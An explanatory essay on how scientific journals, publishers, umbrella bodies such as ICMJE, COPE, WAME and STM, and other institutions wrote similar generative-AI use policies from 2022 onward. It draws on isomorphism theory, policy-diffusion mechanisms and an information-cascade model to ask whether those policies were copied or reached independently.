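# How AI use policies spread and converge across scientific institutions

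## AI use policies and the institutions that write them

An AI use policy is an institution's written rule on whether and how people may use generative AI in work they submit to it or do for it, and what they must disclose. Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since late 2022, scientific journals, research funders and public stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia have written a great many of these policies, and many are similar. For example, journals in unrelated fields refuse to count a chatbot as an author, and their editors give similar reasons. Institutions may have independently recognized a good rule, or a few may have written it early and the rest copied it. How much to trust the rule depends largely on which of these happened, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the policies contain and who writes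 them.

### What a policy contains

*From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI policies of eleven medical journals and two bodies that advise journals. It finds six recurring subjects: authorship, AI-assisted writing, figures and images, peer review, disclosure and enforcement. Four rules cover most of these subjects.

The authorship rule forbids listing an AI tool as an author, usually on grounds of accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Use of AI by Authors* that chatbots cannot be "responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE (2023), adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Neither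 reason depends on how much the tool contributed. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of journal editors at a statistics conference that August, where an audience member asked how credit should work if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author. Two of the editors accepted that AI may eventually supply a major share of a paper's ideas. The panel did not settle the question of credit, and the authorship rule does not either, because it only determines who is accountable for the paper.

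Under the disclosure rule, authors must state which AI tools they used and for what. ICMJE asks for the statement in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that editors may in some circumstances treat failure to disclose as misconduct. The detail required varies. Wiley, a large commercial publisher, exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, asks for the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the affected content. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), also asks for the full prompt and the time of the query where a chatbot helped to produce the results. Authors can't always reconstruct what they did. One researcher in the audience at the editors' panel no longer could after roughly a hundred exchanges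 with many different models. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, advised describing the broad pattern and not attempting a full reconstruction.

Publishers also have to decide which uses of AI are too minor to disclose. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association STM, sorts the uses into nine kinds. STM's earlier guidelines, from 2023, recommend no disclosure for one of these, polishing the language of a text that people wrote, and recommend prohibiting another, presenting AI output as original research data. Each publisher has to decide for itself how to treat the other seven, which include translation, drafting, tidying code and finding references.

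The reviewer rule applies to peer review, in which outside experts read a manuscript in confidence and advise the editor on whether to publish it. (Funders review research proposals in a similar way.) ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that nobody handling a manuscript should upload it to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. Zielinski and colleagues explain that chatbots retain what users enter. Albert told the panel that Wiley also forbids reviewers to have AI generate the report, though they may use it to polish or organise their own thoughts. Confidentiality alone cannot justify this second prohibition, because a model running on the reviewer's own computer would keep the manuscript secret. But the editor would still not get the expert judgement that the reviewer was chosen for.

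Limits on AI images depend on whether a picture serves as evidence. STM's example of an illustration is a scene of people farming in an ancient society, which a human artist might otherwise draw, while graphs of research data fall into a separate category. JAMA prohibits AI-generated clinical images. Yulin Hswen, a JAMA associate editor, told the panel that she opposes AI-made or AI-enhanced pictures of human cells and tissue because they may misrepresent the underlying evidence.

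### Who writes the policies, and who answers to whom

A journal may write its own AI policy or adopt one from elsewhere. *Statistics in Medicine* follows the policy of its publisher, Wiley, while JAMA's editors issue detailed guidance themselves. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI policy when the panel met, so its general standards on authorship and confidentiality applied instead. Abulibdeh and colleagues call a rule "inherited" if the journal defers to outside guidance and "native" if the journal developed it. This distinction matters when counting policies, because fifty journals from one publisher with the same rule may reflect a single decision. Journals also depend on their authors, who can submit a paper elsewhere if they find one journal's demands excessive.

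Many journals follow guidance from umbrella organisations as well as from their publishers. Four of these organisations come up often in AI use policies, and they are quite different from one another.

ICMJE is a small working group of medical editors who meet once a year and pay for the work themselves. Its members are fourteen journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, plus the US National Library of Medicine and WAME. Many other journals use its recommendations voluntarily, but ICMJE "has no authority to monitor or enforce" that use, according to its *Who Should Use the Recommendations?* For years it kept a public list of journals that claimed to follow the recommendations, but it dropped the list in April 2025, partly because many of those journals did not follow them. So a journal's claim to follow ICMJE is weak evidence of what its editors do.

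COPE is a British charity that advises on ethical problems in publishing across all fields. Its income comes mainly from the fees of its members, who include editors, publishers and universities. The members elect its trustees and council, so COPE answers to many of the same people it advises. A journal that joins signals that it intends to apply COPE's principles, and some journals also adopt its text. *Authorship and AI Tools*, a policy of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), begins by stating that the society is a COPE member and has implemented its AI recommendations, and then uses COPE's own wording.

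*A global network for medical journal editors* (Squires, 1995) describes how 22 people from 13 countries founded WAME at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, at the prompting of two editors of an ICMJE journal. WAME invites its members to republish its AI recommendations in their own journals, and its website lists nine that did. Three of the nine have an editor or committee member who helped write the recommendations. ICMJE, by contrast, asks other organisations to link to its text instead of reprinting it.

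The fourth body, STM (the International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers), represents the publishing industry. Publishers set it up in 1969 to promote their interests with governments, according to STM's *Final report Annual Accounts 2023*, and it now has about 170 members in 21 countries. Nine of the eleven people who drafted its classification of AI uses worked for publishers, including Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature. In *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation*, Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum (2025), all members of that group, say that they are not trying to harmonise policies and that decisions stay with publishers and their research communities. The classification may harmonise policies anyway, because publishers that sort AI use into the same nine categories will probably base their rules on those categories.

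Publishers also have a financial interest in AI. *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships* (West, 2026) lists six publishers, including Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Oxford University Press, that have signed or are negotiating deals to license scholarly work to AI companies. These deals are a reason not to treat a publisher's policy as a neutral interpretation of research ethics, though they do not show that commercial interest shaped any rule for authors.

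These four bodies are connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent bodies would be. WAME is a member of ICMJE. COPE describes its statement on AI authorship as joining WAME and the JAMA Network, and JAMA is also an ICMJE member. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), refers editors to WAME, ICMJE and STM for guidance on authorship.

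Funders are outside this network. A public funder such as the US National Institutes of Health answers to a government, and a charitable one answers to its trustees. COPE and ICMJE have no formal authority over either. Funders can reject applications that break their rules, a power the umbrella bodies lack.

Knowledge projects are institutions other than journals that collect or publish knowledge under their own contribution rules. Examples are Wikipedia, arXiv (a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review), the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and open-source software projects. They answer to their contributors in different ways. Wikipedia's volunteers write most of its rules, whereas a company owns Stack Overflow and relies on volunteers to moderate it. No umbrella body advises all knowledge projects. A knowledge project and a medical journal with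 similar rules are less likely to be following a shared authority than two medical journals with similar rules.

### Why they all had to decide at once

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier language models could also produce passable prose, but using them mostly took programming skill or a paid product. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025), who studied medical journals' guidance on AI, point out that ChatGPT was easy to use without a technical background. Authors, peer reviewers, grant applicants and Wikipedia editors all gained access to the same tool within a few weeks. The institutions that received their work had all assumed, usually without writing it down, that a person had produced the text and could answer for it. *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and scholarly manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), WAME's first statement on the subject, noted that some journals had already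 published papers with ChatGPT as a co-author. Editors who received such papers had to accept or refuse the byline, even if their journal had no policy. The number of AI-assisted papers grew quickly. West cites an estimate by Andrew Gray, who searched for words that language models overuse, that AI assisted in writing some 60,000 articles in 2023, or over one per cent of the scholarly articles in a large database.

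### Convergence and diffusion

Many institutions faced the same problem at the same time, and many of them wrote similar rules. They may have copied one another, followed a common authority such as COPE, or learned from evidence that a rule works. Or they may have reached the same answer separately because they started from the same principles, which is known as a common cause.

Suppose that two hundred journals bar chatbots from authorship. If each had seen its own evidence that the rule prevents some harm, their agreement would be a strong argument for it. If all two hundred followed COPE, their agreement carries little more weight than COPE's original reasoning. If they copied one another, the weight rests on the reasoning of whichever journal wrote the rule first and on any checking the later ones did. The common-cause case, in which each editor reasons alone from the principle that authors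 must answer for their work, is the easiest to misread. Agreement then gives independent support to the step from principle to rule, but not to the claim that the rule changes what authors do. A single policy can also have more than one explanation, as when its authorship rule follows from old principles and its disclosure rule uses COPE's words.

Convergence means that policies become more alike over time, whatever the cause. Diffusion is one possible cause, in which one institution's adoption of a policy makes adoption by another more likely. It can occur through copying, learning from another institution's experience, or obeying an authority that has itself adopted the policy. Policies can also converge without diffusion when institutions respond independently to the same cause.

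Drivers turning on their headlights at dusk show the difference between imitation and separate responses to the same conditions. Over about twenty minutes, nearly every car on a road turns on its lights, first a few early ones, then most of the rest, then a few late ones. Imitation would produce the same pattern, but most of the drivers are responding to the dark and would have done the same on an empty road. Neither the order in which the lights came on nor the fact that nearly all of them ended up on proves that any driver influenced another.

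The spread of AI policies does not guarantee that they converge. Journals can all follow ICMJE's advice to have an AI policy and still write different ones. The editors whom Yan and colleagues describe agreed on human accountability and on disclosing consequential assistance, but their journals differed over how much detail to require and which kinds of article to restrict.

Similar AI use policies are stronger evidence of copying when they share a detail that institutions would be unlikely to reach independently, such as an odd phrase, an arbitrary exemption or a mistake. A simple ban on chatbot authors is weaker evidence, because any editor who believes that authors must answer for their work could have arrived at it alone.

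## Theory: why organisations come to have the same rules

Sociologists and political scientists had theories about why organisations end up with the same rules long before journals needed AI policies. The best known comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, it grew partly out of what Powell saw as a young lecturer. Students in colourful clothes would change into business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews, because they believed that nobody would take them seriously otherwise.

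### Three kinds of isomorphism

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work are so similar. They studied organisational fields, each made up of the suppliers, customers, regulators and rival producers that together form a recognisable area of life. Scholarly publishing is one such field, with its authors, publishers, journals and umbrella bodies. Organisations in a new field tend to vary, but they grow alike as they deal with one another more and come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. DiMaggio and Powell call this isomorphism and trace it to pressure, uncertainty and professional training.

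Coercive isomorphism is convergence under pressure from organisations on which others depend, and from the expectations of the surrounding society. A factory, for example, installs pollution controls because the law requires them. The pressure can also be much less direct. DiMaggio and Powell cite neighbourhood groups that believed in participatory democracy but developed a hierarchy because their donors were hierarchical organisations and wanted to deal with somebody in charge. In publishing, a journal is under direct coercive pressure when its owner sets its AI policy. Pressure from ICMJE is much weaker because it cannot enforce its recommendations.

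Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When people don't know which methods work, or their goals are vague, copying an organisation that seems successful is an easy way to get an answer. In the late nineteenth century the Japanese government sent officials abroad to study the French courts, army and police and the British navy and postal system, and modelled its own on them. The copied organisation may not want this or even know about it.

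Normative isomorphism comes from professions. People who trained in similar university departments, read the same professional journals and sit on the same committees tend to see problems the same way, and they keep their habits when they change employers. Many journal editors, for example, are academics, and the same few people sit on several of the bodies that advise them.

DiMaggio and Powell drew several hypotheses from these ideas. The more an organisation depends on another, the more it should resemble that organisation, especially if it has few other sources of support. It should be quicker to copy peers that seem successful if nobody knows how to achieve its goals, or if the goals themselves are ambiguous. It should also become more like the rest of its field the more it hires by academic credentials and the more its managers take part in professional associations. A field should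 converge faster if its organisations have few visible models to choose from.

Scholarly publishing in early 2023 met most of these conditions. No editor knew whether a disclosure rule would change what authors did, only a few policies existed to copy, and many editors belonged to the same associations. The theory therefore predicts that AI use policies would converge quickly. But they would also converge quickly if editors had reasoned separately from shared principles, so quick convergence isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Comparing journals within the field is more useful. If dependence matters, journals with the same owner should have more similar policies than journals with different owners, even when all of them publish in the same discipline and face the same problems.

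DiMaggio and Powell expect all three processes to continue even without evidence that they make an organisation work better. Where there is a gain, they say, it often comes from the similarity itself, because organisations that resemble their peers find it easier to do business, attract staff and qualify for grants. Something similar applies to AI disclosure. If two journals ask for the same details, an author rejected by one can submit to the other without rewriting the AI statement. Authors would benefit from this even if nobody learned anything from the statements.

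DiMaggio and Powell warn that the three types are analytical and that researchers cannot always tell them apart in practice. Their example of a public television station shows why. On the advice of a large consulting firm, the station split itself into divisions, as many corporations had. Its managers doubted that this was more efficient, but they went ahead because they thought it would impress the station's corporate sponsors. Some divisions duplicated one another's work. The station copied a model, but it did so to please organisations on which it depended, and it got the model from professional advisers.

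### Early adopters, late adopters and empty rules

An organisation that adopts a rule early may have different reasons from one that adopts it late. The classic evidence is Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with formal procedures for hiring city employees. Cities adopted it rapidly where their state required it. Where cities could choose, it spread gradually, and their reasons for adopting it seemed to change. DiMaggio and Powell, who cite an earlier version of the study, report that a city's size, its number of immigrants, the class make-up of its population and the presence of a reform movement predicted adoption in the early years, but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the first cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, and later ones to look properly run.

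This inference has a weakness, because the cities with the greatest need for reform probably adopted it first. The remaining cities would then have differed less in need, making need a worse predictor of adoption even if nobody cared about appearances. Reform may also have become easier once other cities had worked out the procedures, so cities with only a mild need would have adopted it too. DiMaggio and Powell mention another study of municipal reform, by David Knoke, which found that regional differences came from cities following neighbours that had already reformed, not from the social composition of their populations.

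The distinction between adopting a rule out of need and adopting it for appearances can be tested on AI policies. If early adopters acted out of need, many of the first journals to ban chatbot authors should already have received a paper that listed a chatbot as an author. If late adopters acted for appearances, many of them should have written their rule without having received one.

An organisation that adopts a rule for appearances has little reason to carry it out. In a 1977 paper that DiMaggio and Powell build on, Meyer and Rowan argued that the formal structure of many organisations reflects what society thinks a proper organisation should have. Schools, hospitals and government offices gain support by having the expected departments, job titles and procedures. Some of these get in the way of the work or contradict each other. The organisation can't drop them without losing support,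 so it keeps the formal structure but lets daily work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

A journal can easily decouple its rules from its practice by publishing a disclosure rule, adding a box to the submission form, and never checking what authors put in it. ICMJE dropped its list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, partly because many did not, which suggests that decoupling was common in medical publishing before journals had AI rules. But an unenforced rule is not necessarily merely symbolic, since an editor may sincerely want to know how authors used AI and have no reliable way to find out.

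A ceremonial rule can come to have real effects. DiMaggio and Powell note that staff hired to run a ceremonial function have an interest in defending it, and that over the long run this can shift power inside the organisation. For example, a publisher may appoint a research-integrity team mainly to reassure authors and funders, and some years later that team may start rejecting papers.

### Four mechanisms of policy diffusion

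Political scientists have approached the same question by studying how one government's policies affect another's. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett proposed four mechanisms to explain why so many countries adopted free-market policies and democratic institutions within a few decades.

In coercion, a powerful state or an international lender threatens sanctions or offers aid to get a government to adopt a policy. In competition, a government changes its policy because a rival has done so and might otherwise attract its investors or customers. In learning, a government draws conclusions from its own experience or other countries' experiments. In emulation, it adopts what admired countries or recognised experts treat as proper, without much evidence of the results. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a review by the same three scholars,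 attributes emulation largely to networks of experts and international organisations that define what counts as progress.

These mechanisms overlap imperfectly with the sociologists' three types. Coercion is much the same in both. Emulation covers both mimetic and normative isomorphism, since a government may copy a peer or accept a professional consensus. Competition is close to what DiMaggio and Powell call competitive isomorphism, in which market pressure removes or reforms organisations that don't suit their environment. They left it to others because they thought it explained the early adoption of new practices better than the later sameness. Learning has no clear counterpart among their three types, which were meant to explain changes that go ahead without evidence of success. The closest is mimetic isomorphism, where an organisation copies peers it believes to be successful. Unlike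 a journal that emulates, a journal that learns looks at what happened after another journal adopted the rule, rather than at which journal it was.

Competition between journals could make their AI policies looser or stricter. A journal that requires authors to disclose every prompt may lose papers to one that requires only a sentence about AI use. But journals also compete for reputation, so an editor might tighten a policy to avoid looking careless next to a stricter rival.

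The best-known attempt to detect all four mechanisms at once is Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), which examined three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence of learning from earlier adopters, competition between nearby cities, imitation of larger cities and coercion by state governments. The effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms. Large cities were less susceptible to competition, imitation and coercion than small ones, and better able to learn. If journals resemble cities in this respect, a big journal with its own policy staff should show more signs of learning than a small one with a part-time editor.

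Most studies have not separated the mechanisms so neatly. Gilardi (2010) wrote that researchers agreed on the main ones but that the evidence was usually too ambiguous to tell them apart, and that learning had been especially hard to pin down. In the conclusion to a book on the spread of markets and democracy, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found much stronger support for competition and emulation than for rational learning. They thought that rational learning, as economics textbooks describe it, requires more information and better inference than governments can manage. An editor in 2023 who wanted to learn whether a disclosure rule worked would have faced the same difficulty. The editor would have needed to know how many authors used AI, how many of them said so, and what would have happened without the rule.

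### Similar policies without any influence

All four mechanisms assume that one institution's choice affects another's. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, showed how easily researchers can be wrong about whether such influence exists. In their model, governments choose among policies, knowing each one's ideological position but not its practical benefits. Over two periods, a government can try a policy, see how it does, and choose again. In one version of the model each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other it also learns from other governments' experiments.

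The two versions produce many of the same patterns. Volden and colleagues conclude that governments that ignored each other could have produced much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion.

Journals that learn the same lesson independently can appear to be imitating one another. Suppose that twenty journals start by asking authors for their full chatbot prompts, and that the prompts turn out to be useless to editors. A journal that receives a thousand papers a month will discover this from its own authors' prompts within weeks, while one that receives ten may take a year. The large journals will therefore drop the requirement first and the small ones last, which is the same order we would see if the small journals were imitating the large ones.

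Here the common cause is a fact about prompts that every journal could discover for itself. The arrival of ChatGPT could have been another common cause. A common cause is therefore an alternative explanation to all four mechanisms, and a researcher has to rule it out before asking which of them was at work.

Volden and colleagues also point to differences between the two versions of their model that could help researchers tell them apart. In a computer simulation of governments making policy, Christian Adam found that clusters of similar policies can mislead researchers into seeing diffusion where there is none. He recommends looking instead for governments that change their policies while their politics stay the same, since a shift in ideology cannot explain those changes. The equivalent for a journal would be a policy that changes while the editor, the publisher and the umbrella body's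 advice stay the same.

Timing and similarity therefore both need support from other evidence. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study the abandonment of policies as well as their adoption. This is useful for AI use policies because an editor needs a reason to drop a rule, whereas in early 2023 simply having a rule appealed to nearly everyone.

### The information cascade

A sensible editor can have good reason to imitate. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason correctly and have no wish to conform may all end up ignoring their own information. In its opening example, a second referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper should think somewhat less of it. A third referee, who learns of two rejections, should think less of it still, even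 though the second rejection may have been strongly influenced by the first.

If we replace the individuals in their basic model with journals, the journals decide one after another whether to adopt a rule, such as requiring authors to submit their full prompts. The rule is either good or bad for all of them, and at the start both are equally likely. Each journal has one piece of private evidence, perhaps a complaint or a small trial, which points to the right answer with a probability p greater than one half. A journal can see what earlier journals decided, but not the evidence they had. If its information is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

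Suppose the rule is in fact good. Journal A has only its own evidence, so it adopts the rule with probability p. Journal B can work out A's evidence from A's decision. If B's own evidence agrees, B makes the same decision as A. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and B tosses a coin to decide.

A and B can therefore both adopt the rule in two ways. Both may have favourable evidence, which has probability p². Or A's evidence may be favourable and B's unfavourable, with the coin landing on adoption, which has probability p(1 − p)/2. Adding these gives:

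- Both adopt the good rule: p² + p(1 − p)/2 = p(1 + p)/2
- Both reject it: (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2
- One adopts and the other rejects: p(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, these probabilities are 59.5, 19.5 and 21 per cent.

If A and B have both adopted the rule, journal C should adopt it too, even if its own evidence is unfavourable. Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the rule is good as if it is bad (0.595 divided by 0.195, or 3.05), while C's evidence is 2.33 times as likely if the rule is bad (0.7 divided by 0.3). Together these give odds of 1.31 to 1 in favour of the rule, a probability of 57 per cent. C should adopt the rule for any p above one half, because the combined odds simplify to (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is then greater than 1.

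C would also have adopted the rule if its evidence had been favourable, so journal D learns nothing about C's evidence from C's decision. D therefore has the same information from others as C had, reasons in the same way and adopts the rule too, as does every journal after it. This is an information cascade, and in this model it never ends by itself. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way.

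If A and B disagree, C can tell that their evidence pointed in opposite directions. C disregards both and relies on its own evidence, as A did, and the process begins again with C and D. It rarely restarts many times before a cascade begins. If p is 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten journals is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04 per cent.

The probability that the line eventually ends up in a given cascade is the probability that a pair of journals starts that cascade, divided by the probability that the pair starts either one, which is 1 − p(1 − p), or 0.79. This gives 0.195/0.79, or about 25 per cent, for the wrong cascade and about 75 per cent for the right one. Adding more journals doesn't change these probabilities, so the two hundredth journal is just as likely to be wrong as the twentieth.

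The table compares this with a journal that decides alone, and with a group of eleven journals that show one another their evidence and follow the majority.

| How often each journal's evidence is right (p) | Wrong if a journal decides alone | Wrong at the end of a cascade | Wrong if eleven journals pool their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

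It is rational for each journal to follow earlier journals, because doing so is slightly better than deciding alone. But it is far worse than pooling evidence, because almost none of what the later journals know gets used. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same comparison between seeing others' actions and seeing their private evidence, or signals. When people can see the signals, even someone who follows the crowd adds to what everyone knows, and a long enough run of contrary evidence will change everybody's mind. An AI policy usually states a decision and a reason of principle but seldom reports what the editors observed, so it is much closer to an action than to a signal.

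The model resembles publishing more closely if one organisation has slightly better evidence than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that slight differences between individuals can turn one of them into a leader whom everyone follows. Suppose that an umbrella body moves first and is right 71 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for each journal. A journal whose own evidence points the other way will still follow the umbrella body, because the body's evidence is slightly better, and so will all the others. The whole field is then wrong 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without a leader, because the umbrella body's small advantage does not make up for the loss of journal B's independent evidence.

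Cascades are also fragile. However long the line, everyone in it relies on about two pieces of evidence, so one new public finding can disturb it. With p at 0.7, the odds behind a cascade in favour of a rule are 3.05 to 1. A single published study against the rule, no more reliable than one journal's private evidence, lowers them to 1.31 to 1, and the next journal with unfavourable evidence of its own will then reject the rule. Such a study would have little effect in a field that had learned from two hundred separate trials.

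The model fits journals badly in some respects. It assumes that everyone decides in a known order, but many editors were drafting policies in the same few weeks of 2023 and could not have seen each other's decisions. Journals that decide at the same moment use their own evidence and can't form a cascade. The model also assumes that a rule is equally good for everyone, while a ban on AI images may suit a pathology journal and be pointless for one in pure mathematics. It leaves out umbrella bodies that can persuade or put pressure on members, and authors who might go elsewhere. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of variations on the model and finds that observing others can lead to efficient use of information or to inaccurate decisions, depending on the setting. The model shows that near-universal agreement can rest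 on the evidence of two institutions, even if every editor reasons perfectly, but the 25 per cent is not an estimate of how many AI rules are wrong.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different patterns in when institutions adopt a rule, how they word it, whom they cite, how much their rules vary and when they change them. The table sets out these predictions. It separates imitation from professional norms because an odd phrase taken from another journal suggests imitation, while a phrase taken from COPE suggests the influence of professional norms.

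| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Citations | Variation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Soon after an authority's order or deadline | The authority's own text, or close to it | The authority | Little under one authority, more between authorities | When the authority changes its rule |
| Professional norms | After guidance from a professional body | Shared terms and stock reasons | Umbrella bodies | Little within a profession, more between professions | After the body updates its guidance |
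| Imitation | After a prominent peer, one by one | Copied, including odd details and mistakes | The peer, or nobody | Little, with clusters around a few models | Rare, unless the model changes |
| Information cascade | Rapid once two or three early movers agree | Can differ, since only the decision has to be visible | Others' decisions, without results | Very little on the main choice | Sudden, after modest public evidence |
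| Competition | After a rival's move | Own words | Unlikely to mention the rival | Similar among journals that share authors | When rivals loosen or tighten their rules |
| Learning | After results become available | Own words, fitted to local needs | Trials, audits or experience | Differs where conditions differ | When new evidence arrives, including repeal |
| Common cause | Bunched after a shared event, in no special order | Different words for the same principle | Older principles, or the event | Agreement where the principle settles the matter, disagreement elsewhere | Separately, when the technology or the problem changes |

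No single column is enough to show why rules match. Timing is the weakest evidence, because almost every explanation is consistent with a burst of adoption after November 2022. Shared wording is better evidence, but only that text was copied, since an editor may decide on a rule independently and then borrow a sentence to express it. Citations can mislead because a journal may cite COPE to look respectable, or copy a rival without saying so. Variation is most informative where a principle leaves a choice open. Accountability rules out chatbot authors, but it doesn't determine whether editors should exempt grammar checking or ask for the date of each query. If they agree on those too, something besides the principle is probably responsible.

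Revision may be the strongest evidence that an organisation has learned. A journal that drops a rule because its own records showed no benefit has learned something, whatever its reasons for adopting the rule. But if fifty journals revise their policies in the month after COPE does, they are following COPE again, and any learning took place at COPE.

Researchers in this area have also tended to favour one explanation before testing the others. In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how their colleagues had used DiMaggio and Powell's essay, including 26 articles that tried to measure its concepts. They found that mimetic isomorphism, or imitation, had received attention far out of proportion to its place in the essay, and that only two of the 26 articles measured all three types of isomorphism. Researchers usually inferred imitation when organisations adopted a practice after similar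 organisations had done so. Pressure from a powerful partner or shared professional training could often have produced the same pattern, but researchers who had not measured these could not tell.

Studies of AI use policies could easily repeat this mistake. If two journals publish the same sentence about chatbots, it may have come from a publisher that owns both, or from COPE, to which both belong, or one editor may have copied it from the other's website. A comparison of the texts alone would count all three as imitation, so researchers also need to record who owns each journal, which bodies it belongs to and when each version of the sentence appeared.

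## Documents: how the first journal rules spread, 2022 to 2024

Most of the first journal rules on generative AI appeared between January and May 2023. They are dated, and many name the texts or principles behind them, so a reader can work out who could have copied whom. They also show what reasons each editor or committee gave and whether anyone had evidence.

### The first chatbot authors

By mid-January 2023 at least four papers credited a chatbot as an author, Stokel-Walker reported in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a news story in *Nature*. A preprint on medical education, posted on medRxiv in December 2022, listed ChatGPT among its twelve authors. The same month, ChatGPT shared a byline in *Oncoscience* with Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs a drug-discovery company. *Nurse Education in Practice* credited it on an editorial in January, and the editor-in-chief said the credit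 was his own oversight. The earliest of the four, posted on a French server in June 2022, listed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a co-author. One journal rejected that paper, and a second accepted it with GPT-3 still on the byline.

Only four papers set off a change of policy across publishing. *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, called the publishers' response a "knee jerk reaction" and criticized it for ignoring the tool's many other uses. The writer thought some of the bylines were experiments meant to test the limits of authorship.

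Stokel-Walker asked several publishers and preprint servers, and all said that a chatbot could not be an author. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, said that authorship carries accountability, which nobody can effectively apply to a language model. Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, pointed out that software cannot consent to the server's terms of use or grant the right to distribute a paper. Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, said that authors take on legal responsibility, so only people should be listed. He added that authors had put pets and fictional people on bylines before, which he considered "a checking issue rather than a policy issue".

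These interviews are the closest the record comes to independent answers from separate institutions. The editors gave their views before they could read one another's in the story, and their reasons differ in ways that fit their jobs, though some may have talked to each other beforehand. After the story came out, anyone drafting a rule could see what these editors thought. Lapeña (2023), who was WAME's secretary and edits a Philippine medical journal, dates the story to 18 January.

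Not all the early adopters in the story were responding to a known case of their own. medRxiv had received a paper with a chatbot author. The publisher Taylor & Francis had not, and Sigurdsson knew of none on arXiv, but both organizations were already working on policies. They may have wanted to look careful, but a one-sentence rule is also a sensible precaution against a problem that others have already had.

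### January to May 2023

The first formal rule came from a computer science conference. In the first week of January, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited papers containing text generated by a language model. The rule did not mention authorship.

In WAME's recommendations, issued on 20 January, Zielinski and colleagues took their authorship rule from criteria that ICMJE had published before ChatGPT existed. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help to draft or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Zielinski and colleagues argued that a chatbot fails the last two in particular. They also cited a preprint in which only 6 per cent of the references that ChatGPT produced were correct, and a news report that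 researchers struggled to tell its abstracts from real ones. Both are good reasons for authors to check what a chatbot writes, but the authorship rule doesn't depend on either.

In its issue of 26 January, *Nature* announced two principles for all the journals of its publisher, Springer Nature. A language model could not be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Researchers who used one should say so in the methods or acknowledgements. The editorial defended the second principle by appealing to science's tradition of openness about methods, and it expected other publishers to adopt similar principles. *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeated a report from the same day that thousands of journals had changed their policies within a week. Those changes came from far fewer decisions, since Springer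 Nature's one decision covered all of its journals.

*Science* also barred AI authors on 26 January and, unlike *Nature*, banned AI-written text. JAMA followed on 31 January with an editorial by its editors, *Nonhuman "Authors" and Implications for the Integrity of Scientific Publication* (Flanagin, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2023). According to NIEHS, a US government health research institute, the JAMA Network discouraged AI-generated text but allowed it if authors described it clearly.

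COPE published its position statement on 13 February. The statement cites no studies, and in it COPE "joins" WAME and the JAMA Network on authorship. In an overview of the debate from about the same time, COPE (2023) said that "firm guidance is likely yet to come" and reported that ChatGPT's output, when it was asked, was that it did not meet ICMJE's criteria. On 23 March, more than five weeks after telling authors to disclose their use of AI, COPE held the forum recorded in *AI and fake papers* (2023). The discussion questions included whether using AI to write an article is acceptable at all, whether anyone can detect it, and why detecting it would matter.

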